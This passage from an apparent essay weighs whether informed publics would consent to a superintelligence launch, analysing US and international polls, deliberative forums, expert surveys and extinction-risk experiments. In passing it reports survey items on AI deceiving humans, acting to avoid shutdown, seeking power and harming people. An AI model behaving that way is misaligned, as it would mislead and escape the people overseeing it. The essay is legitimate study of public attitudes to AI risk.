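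People can want AI to develop more slowly and still want superintelligence eventually. But their preference is somewhat at odds with Bostrom's timing advice. He would have developers move quickly toward the technology and save most of the delay for just before deployment, while people who think AI is developing too fast object to speed in that earlier stage. Many of them may also be worried about ordinary harms. In the Pew survey, 71% expected greater use of AI to make their personal information less secure, which is a good reason to want a slower pace whatever one thinks about extinction.

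Support for regulation hardly counts against the premise, since Barnett himself predicted that an informed group would want more regulation and roughly the current pace of development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* poll in September 2026 found that Americans held a view close to this, wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. Most still worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

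So current opinion is clearly against launching superintelligence under present conditions, but it doesn't rule out that most Americans would agree to it after a pause and under strict rules.

### Opinion in other countries

These polls cover only the United States, and people in some other countries are much more favorable toward AI. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Eighty-three percent agreed in China and 80% in Indonesia, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

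The gap may be smaller than it looks. Ipsos surveys people online, and in countries such as China and Indonesia its respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Enthusiasm for AI products also doesn't mean acceptance of a risk of extinction. For example, a farmer in Java might love an app that diagnoses crop disease and have no opinion about superintelligence.

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more excited or more concerned. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Americans were among the most worried, with 50% more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

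These differences between countries somewhat support the factual premise. If Americans are unusually wary, their answers understate the support a world majority might give. People in poorer countries may also have more to gain, as Jones's model suggests. But the differences make unanimous agreement less likely, and an Indonesian who accepts the risk can't accept it on behalf of a worried American. They also suggest that national experience and political culture affect people's views as much as facts about the technology do, since those facts are the same in every country.

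### How firm the answers are

Small changes in a poll question can produce very different results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters wanted AI developed carefully to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted it developed rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Three months later, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the riskier option for 43%, strict regulation was for 33%, and 23% weren't sure.

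Caution still came out ahead, but with far less than 80% support. In the RAND survey, 72% of Americans rated the importance of leading in AI at six or higher out of ten. A defender of fast development could reasonably argue that polls on pace leave out this concern, which respondents would want to consider.

The same problem affects polls about banning superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* covers an older YouGov poll of 1,118 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, another group that campaigns on AI. The 63% who wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence were about twice the share who chose "never" in the Future of Life Institute's survey, which also offered the option of waiting for proof of safety. The samples and dates differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the support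 for prevention probably comes from people who would accept superintelligence under some conditions.

Industry polls have the opposite slant. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted for the technology trade group TechNet, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 and reported that 55% were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their lives. Three months later, Pew asked people how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, and 23% expected a positive impact while 31% expected a negative one. Pew also let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, or that they didn't know, and 46% chose one of these answers. Someone who likes using ChatGPT to write emails could honestly give TechNet an optimistic answer and Pew an uncertain one.

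People also agree with statements that seem to conflict. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. These views are compatible, since a worker may feel pressed to keep up because the technology is moving too fast. The Future of Life Institute's results are harder to reconcile, because at least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow, regulated development and an immediate pause (the two shares add up to 137%). Treating AI like ordinary software was also among the three most popular approaches.

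Many people haven't settled on who should be in charge of AI, either. Sargent and colleagues asked whom respondents would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers interpret this as having no opinion. It could just as well mean that people trusted nobody on the list, which would be much more worrying for anyone who wants to build superintelligence with public consent. Among the other options, respondents preferred partnerships between several countries or between government and business, though most also wanted the United States to lead.

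When a pollster mentions AI, respondents may picture something very different from superintelligence. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted with The Economist from May 29 to June 1, 47% of Americans aged 45 and over and 38% of younger adults thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning. A person who thinks AI reasons badly may want it slowed down because she finds it unreliable, and we can infer little from her answer about whether she would trust a system that reasoned far better than she does.

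The polls still have some value despite these problems, because most people keep preferring caution to speed when many different pollsters ask them in many different ways. The size of that majority is much less certain.

### Genetically modified food and shared risks

Barnett replies more generally that people's behavior is a better guide than their survey answers. Barnett's example is genetically modified food, which many people distrust but eat.

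Americans do eat a lot of genetically modified food. More than 90% of the corn and soybeans grown in the United States is genetically modified. But most Americans had no easy way to tell what they were eating, because food companies didn't have to disclose it nationally until 2022. When William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University surveyed Americans in 2013, only 43% knew that supermarkets sold such food, and only 26% believed they had ever eaten any. Eating it unknowingly doesn't show that people have overcome their doubts about it.

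Better evidence for Barnett comes from Vermont, which briefly required labels on genetically modified food in 2016. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to the food then fell there by 19% compared with the rest of the country. So some of the opposition was shallow, and it eased when people could see which products were modified. One possible reason is that labels let shoppers avoid the food, whereas people could not opt out of a superintelligence.

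Even a perfect example about food would be a poor guide to superintelligence, because the risks of superintelligence would be shared. When a shopper buys genetically modified corn, most of the risk she worries about falls on her, and she can avoid it by buying something else. When a risk is shared, one person's purchase barely changes the danger she faces. A fisherman may catch as many cod as he can and still vote for a strict quota, because fishing less on his own would cost him money without saving the cod. His catch is therefore not evidence that he opposes the quota.

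The same is true of AI products. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and their use alone creates a 10% risk of extinction, with each user equally responsible. If one of them quits, the risk falls by one in ten billion. At $10 million for a life, roughly what US agencies use when assessing safety rules, that reduction in her own risk of death is worth a tenth of a cent to her. If everyone quit, the reduction would be worth about $1 million to her. She could sensibly pay $20 a month for a chatbot and also support a law that shut down every company that makes one.

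A completely impartial person would also count the other eight billion lives. On these assumptions, quitting would save 0.8 of a life on average, so she should cancel her subscription. Keeping it shows that she isn't completely impartial, but not that she accepts the 10% risk.

Polls show that many people use AI even though they think it is advancing too quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, though they changed the wording of the question between surveys. In the same 2026 survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Even if every non-user held that view, 12% of adults would have to both hold it and use chatbots, which is about a quarter of all users. The true share is almost certainly higher. Adults under 30 were also more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, even though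 they use chatbots more.

Wider use hasn't made the public more enthusiastic about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University (2026) found that attitudes cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. A defender of building advanced AI can fairly reply that using a chatbot teaches people little about superintelligence, but then she can't also treat their use of it as an informed choice.

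Barnett's point about the difference between public and private judgments is stronger. Pew found that 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. People may be more willing to try AI in their own lives than their opinions about policy suggest. But more adults expected AI to harm them personally than to benefit them.

### Whether people vote on it

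Political behavior might reveal what people think about a shared risk, even if purchases can't. Voting has some of the same weakness as buying, since one ballot rarely decides anything. But a law binds everyone, so a voter can support a limit on AI without being the only one to give up its benefits. A person who really fears superintelligence should care whether candidates would restrict it.

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But people can call AI urgent and still care more about other issues, such as the price of groceries. When asked to name the country's most important problem in their own words, Americans usually mention the economy, immigration or the government itself, and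 through 2025 hardly any mentioned AI.

This is the best behavioral evidence for doubting the polls. A majority that wants AI to slow down but votes entirely on other issues may not want it very much. But the doubt applies equally to support for AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between February 27 and March 3, 34% thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 57% thought the opposite (Washington Times, 2026). Probably few people in either group chose a candidate because of their view of AI.

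Voters who do care about AI may also have no candidate who shares their view. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. If both candidates avoid the subject, a voter who wants a ban on superintelligence can't express that by choosing between them, and voting for one because of taxes isn't evidence that she has changed her mind.

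Ortutay and Sanders note that the data centers behind AI projects had become prominent in major American races before the 2026 midterm elections. But someone who votes against a candidate because he doesn't want a data center near his house may be willing to have one built in another state. Elections would show whether people accept superintelligence only if candidates openly disagreed about it, as Häggström wants them to.

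## What people say once they have heard the benefits and the risks

Candidates have not yet given voters a real choice about superintelligence, so the best evidence of informed opinion comes from researchers who tell people about some of AI's benefits or risks and then ask what they think. It helps to know first whether people want what AI's supporters promise.

### Long life, abundance and who gets them

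Most people seem to want a much longer life if they can stay healthy. In early 2025, an amateur pollster asked Americans online whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth and be able to change their minds later. Sixty-six percent said yes, 14% said no, and the rest weren't sure. The pollster ran 20 to 30 such surveys, with only 200 to 500 people in each, and weighted the answers to match the US population.

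People are less keen on living much longer when nobody promises them good health. In 2013, Pew asked about 2,000 Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slowed aging and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% would, and 56% would not. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 people how long they would want to live if they were guaranteed physical and mental health, and 797 wanted to live to 120 or longer. The two samples differ, but the results fit Bostrom's view that people who see little value in extra years are picturing illness and decline.

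Wanting a longer life for oneself is different from wanting society to pursue it. When the amateur pollster asked whether greatly extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, 35% said yes and 35% said no. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 83% of Americans thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Only 58% thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% thought it was a bad one. Those two questions differ in both the technology and the benefit, so either could explain the lower support.

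Respondents were less enthusiastic about abundance than about health. The amateur pollster asked whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well because robots did everything else. Just 51% thought so, and 25% thought it would be worse. When the question replaced the robots with magic, support fell to 38%. Only 39% favored a tenfold raise for everyone, after inflation, and 19% opposed it. Some respondents may have thought the offer sounded too good to be true, and others may think people need work to give their lives meaning. In Jones's model, a cautious person who already lives comfortably won't risk much for more wealth, but many Americans apparently have doubts about more wealth even when it carries no risk.

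People also doubt that they would get a fair share of the benefits. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of US adults by the polling company Public First. Respondents most often picked faster science and higher productivity as important potential benefits of AI, while only 7% picked higher wages. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, about a quarter expected AI to be highly beneficial to them personally, and almost half thought it highly risky for society.

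People may oppose even a benefit they want if they have no choice about it. Dupont and colleagues found that 37% supported using AI to diagnose patients. Support rose to 61% if patients could choose whether to use it and to 70% if a human doctor checked the results. Two-thirds opposed it if patients had to use it. Launching superintelligence would be more like the compulsory version, since nobody could opt out.

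### Wanting the benefits but not the technology

The amateur pollster also asked whether building superintelligence was a good idea. Only 6% thought so, and 75% thought it was a bad idea. Yet two-thirds of Americans in the same set of small surveys wanted to live forever in good health, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could let them live for centuries.

A defender of the factual premise could plausibly say that these people haven't connected the two. When the pollster described superhuman AI, only 35% thought it would ever be possible, up from 25% in mid-2025. In Public First's survey, 23% called creating a superintelligence a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to create one. Only about 30% thought it likely that a superintelligence would radically speed up economic growth, while 47% expected it to seek power for itself and 40% expected it to try to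 destroy human civilization. Most of these people had not weighed a cure for aging against extinction, because they didn't expect a benefit that large.

But better information could also make them more worried. In the same survey, only 22% put the chance of a superintelligence causing human extinction within a century above 10%. As earlier sections noted, many people who follow the subject put the risk from AI at around 10%, and some put it much higher. An honest briefing would have to mention those estimates as well as the medical benefits, and many listeners would hear estimates higher than their own.

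Many people already accept that the benefits are real and still refuse consent. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66% of respondents considered abundance a good reason to build superhuman AI, but only 16% wanted companies to build it through normal business or as fast as possible. At least half of respondents therefore saw abundance as a good reason to build it but did not support building it on those terms.

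Relatively few reject AI on principle, though. Eom and colleagues asked whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 27% agreed while 50% disagreed. When asked whether those benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI, 36% agreed, 34% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The researchers had described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and face-recognition apps, so respondents weren't judging superintelligence. Still, these answers suggest that many people would at least listen to an argument about benefits.

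### How arguments change the answers

People change their views when they hear one side of the case. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Those who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidize AI. This helps a defender who thinks better news about AI would soften opposition. But cleaner energy is a much smaller matter than extinction, and a company could use the same method to sell people something bad for them.

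An evening at Harvard in March 2026 had the opposite effect. Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, argued for 13 minutes that it would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

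That exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges. The average rose only from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten people who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

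The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its members don't represent the public well. The newcomers had also heard the case mainly from one persuasive speaker, and a talk by Bostrom might have convinced them that superintelligence should be built soon. Nobody asked them whether any benefit would justify the risk.

Hearing from both sides seems to matter less. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities told 2,444 Americans that some technology leaders wanted to pause certain AI research and that others disagreed. Fifty-one percent supported a pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% support with several wordings, so mentioning the disagreement may have lowered support. But one of YouGov's wordings also mentioned the opposing view, and 60% still supported a pause. Comparing separate polls is also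 weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to hear different arguments.

People react more strongly when the alternatives change. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. The institute, which favors regulation, tried to present most options with the strongest objection to each. One option was a ban on companies building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

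| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when they could choose mandatory standards instead. Many voters who seem to want a ban may therefore just object to having no rules. Similarly, support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

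This is the best survey evidence that most Americans would accept more powerful AI under some conditions. But the standards they chose would require companies to prevent AI from evading human control, and voters could reasonably assume that the safeguards would work. The AI Policy Institute didn't ask whether they would accept safeguards with a 10% chance of failing and killing everyone. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, although that question didn't mention any downside to waiting.

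Adding one more consideration can also change which side gets more support. Dupont and colleagues asked whether the US should develop AI rapidly to keep the most powerful systems or develop it responsibly, even if countries like China took the lead. Forty-three percent chose rapid development and 35% chose responsible development. Anyone who briefs the public on superintelligence could affect the result as much by how much they say about China as by anything they say about medicine.

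### Extinction when the future looks good

Barnett cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) to argue that people care mainly about those alive today. The psychologists used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80% of people or everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which step was worse, from no deaths to 80%, or from 80% to everyone.

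The second step kills fewer people but ends humanity, so someone who finds it worse must think extinction is bad for some reason beyond the number of deaths. Parfit found it worse and expected most people to disagree with him, which they did, at least when the researchers gave them no further information. The table shows the share who found the second step worse, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

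| What participants considered | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The same catastrophes among zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People becoming unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| A very long future, better than today in every way | 77% | 67% | 77% |

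The zebra and infertility versions help explain the low figure for the basic question. When people picture most of humanity dying, they think about the victims and hardly notice the loss of the future. More people notice that loss when the question is about zebras or when nobody is killed.

Barnett's reading fits the first row, but the factual premise is about informed people, who would have heard about humanity's possible future. A supporter of superintelligence would probably describe something close to the last row, with no war, less suffering and much happier people. Most participants who read that description found extinction uniquely bad. So the promise of such a future may make people more anxious to protect humanity's chance of reaching it, and more willing to wait for a safer launch.

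It could also make them more willing to launch. In the experiment, humanity got the wonderful future as long as it survived. If people thought that only superintelligence could bring about that future, they would see refusing superintelligence as losing it too. The participants also gave up nothing by answering, whereas real people could die while waiting for a safer launch. Schubert and colleagues didn't ask participants to trade years of their own life for humanity's future, so we can't learn from the study how many would.

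The researchers also gave participants a short test of whether they stop to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In both countries, people who scored higher were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. If a defender imagines people who reason more carefully and also know more, those people may care more about humanity's future than the public does now. The test measures only one kind of careful thinking, but the results give the defender no reason to assume that better reasoning would favor a quick launch.

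### When citizens study AI together

Reading a short message about advanced AI is not enough to understand it. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of people, give some of them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *Deliberative Polling* (qfrerichs22d, 2019), a post on an effective altruism forum, proposed holding such a poll on artificial general intelligence because a brief introduction doesn't give people time to think through what it could mean for them.

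Organizers have since used similar methods for other questions about AI. In 2024, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab published results from a forum it had run with Meta. More than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice and how humanlike they should be. In March that year, about 450 randomly chosen people in Taiwan discussed what to do about scams and false information made with AI. While Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union that year, it brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens for three weekends to advise on how Europe should use and govern AI.

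These discussions covered how people should use and govern AI, but not how fast companies should develop superintelligence or how much risk of extinction would be acceptable. A Brazilian participant who spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave may have learned a lot about AI without considering whether she would risk her life for a cure for aging.

But the discussions do show that recruiting a random group of people and helping them study AI is affordable. Greenblatt proposed to Barnett a group of only 100 people, less than a tenth the size of Meta's forum. His plan would cost more per person because it would take months instead of a weekend, but a company spending billions of dollars on AI could easily pay for it.

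The company probably shouldn't choose the briefing materials, though. Meta had an interest in what people concluded about chatbots, and an AI developer would have a far greater interest in people approving superintelligence. An organization that campaigns for a ban would have an interest in people rejecting it. Supporters and critics could write the materials together and both take questions from participants.

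Some people want such deliberation to become a permanent part of how countries govern AI. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the center of international decisions. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister during its assembly. Governments that adopt these ideas could put superintelligence on the agenda as well as chatbots and scams.

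### What people who know more think

Another way to guess what informed people would choose is to look at those who already know a lot about AI. The Future of Life Institute scored its respondents on 16 questions about what AI can do now. Among high scorers, 72% thought companies should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, compared with 49% of low scorers. Support for building it under present conditions was 13% among high scorers and 23% among low scorers.

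This appears to count against the factual premise. Knowledge also made little difference to the appeal of the benefit that should matter most in Bostrom's argument. Fifty-five percent of both high and low scorers considered ending disease, aging and death a good reason to build superhuman AI. But 79% of high scorers thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build it, compared with 48% of low scorers.

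The test itself may have produced some of that pattern. Two of the abilities it covered were deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. People who knew that AI could already do these things scored higher, and also had an obvious reason to fear it. People who did well on a test about AI's successes in medicine might have been more hopeful. High scorers were also older than average, and older people in this survey were more cautious anyway.

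People who call themselves knowledgeable lean the other way. In the same survey, 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning and 39% of low scorers. Some self-described experts may know less than they think, and others may know a lot about building AI systems but little about how those systems could go wrong.

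Professional researchers are also more hopeful about AI than the public. In 2025, Pew published a comparison of more than 5,000 US adults with about 1,000 AI experts who had been authors or speakers at AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 56% of the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes wide gaps between experts and the public on employment, the economy and healthcare.

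People who understand AI expect more good from it than the public does, which is probably the defender's best evidence. But their optimism doesn't mean they want less regulation. In Pew's comparison, 56% of the experts worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, as did 58% of the public. A researcher can also be right about how AI will benefit the economy without knowing how much risk a retired teacher would accept for that benefit.

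In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the average was 16%. In Bostrom's model, launching at a 5% risk is better than never launching under every assumption in the earlier table. Yet the researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so even people with similar training can estimate the risk without agreeing on whether to take it.

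*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled machine learning researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least are the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading more might make some of them more worried. The pattern could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

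On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories knew the technology well, and many had a financial interest in its success, so a defender of hypothetical consent can't easily argue that they would favor speed if they understood AI.

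The letter is evidence that some well-informed people would attach conditions to any agreement. It is consistent with Pew's findings, because someone can expect great things from AI and still want governments to be able to slow it down. It also doesn't refute the factual premise, because signatories could want superintelligence eventually, and asking for tools to control its pace is much weaker than asking for a ban.

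### Who chooses to answer

The employees who signed the letter are not a random sample of AI workers. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it. AI workers as a whole aren't a random sample of informed people, either. People who expect AI to do great good are more likely to take jobs building it, while those who find it frightening may go into safety research or leave the field. Pew's conference speakers had also chosen careers in AI, which may partly explain their optimism.

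Surveys of researchers have a similar problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the danger of extinction for granted. About one in seven of those invited answered, or 2,778 researchers. If others refused for the same reason as Dietterich, the survey would overrepresent worried researchers.

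AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* replies that the invitation mentioned only progress in the field and offered money for responding. Most people would have learned about the extinction questions after they had started, and three-quarters of those who agreed to take the survey answered at least one of them. Fear of extinction is therefore less likely to have determined who took part. This doesn't explain why the other six in seven people invited didn't respond, though many busy people ignore surveys on any subject.

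A deliberative poll partly avoids self-selection by inviting people at random and then informing them. Some will still refuse to come, but organizers can compare those who accept with the rest of the population, which they can't do with people who became informed because they already loved or feared AI.

### The risk people would accept

None of these surveys, experiments and panels asked a representative group of people who had studied both sides what chance of everyone dying they would accept in return for much longer and healthier lives. The factual premise depends on the answer. Researchers have come close by asking about the parts of this question separately. For example, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks how likely AI is to cause extinction in the next decade or two, and then whether to accelerate AI progress, keep its current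 rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and wants to keep the current rate may have accepted that risk, or may not have thought about the two answers together.

On the website *should we build asi*, visitors vote, as if in a global referendum, on whether to build a superintelligence. It has a 90% chance of curing all diseases, letting people live as long as they want and making everyone richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Anyone can visit the site, and people who care about AI are the most likely to do so, so even a large number of votes wouldn't reliably show what the public thinks. The Future of Life Institute's *superintelligence survey*, which accompanied a book by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, attracted 14,866 responses, also from people who had chosen to take it.

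In a poll on an effective altruism forum, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good, the median respondent put the lowest probability of doom that would make it unacceptable to develop AI as capable as people at 1%. Only a handful of people replied, and most were probably familiar with arguments about extinction, so the result is very weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

The website's question also leaves out the option of waiting. After the discussions in a deliberative poll, the organizers could give each person one of several risk levels, such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and ask whether they would launch now, wait ten years for a safer system or never launch. If most people accepted a 1% risk and almost nobody accepted 10%, a defender of the consent argument would have to show that the real risk was close to 1% before claiming that people would agree.
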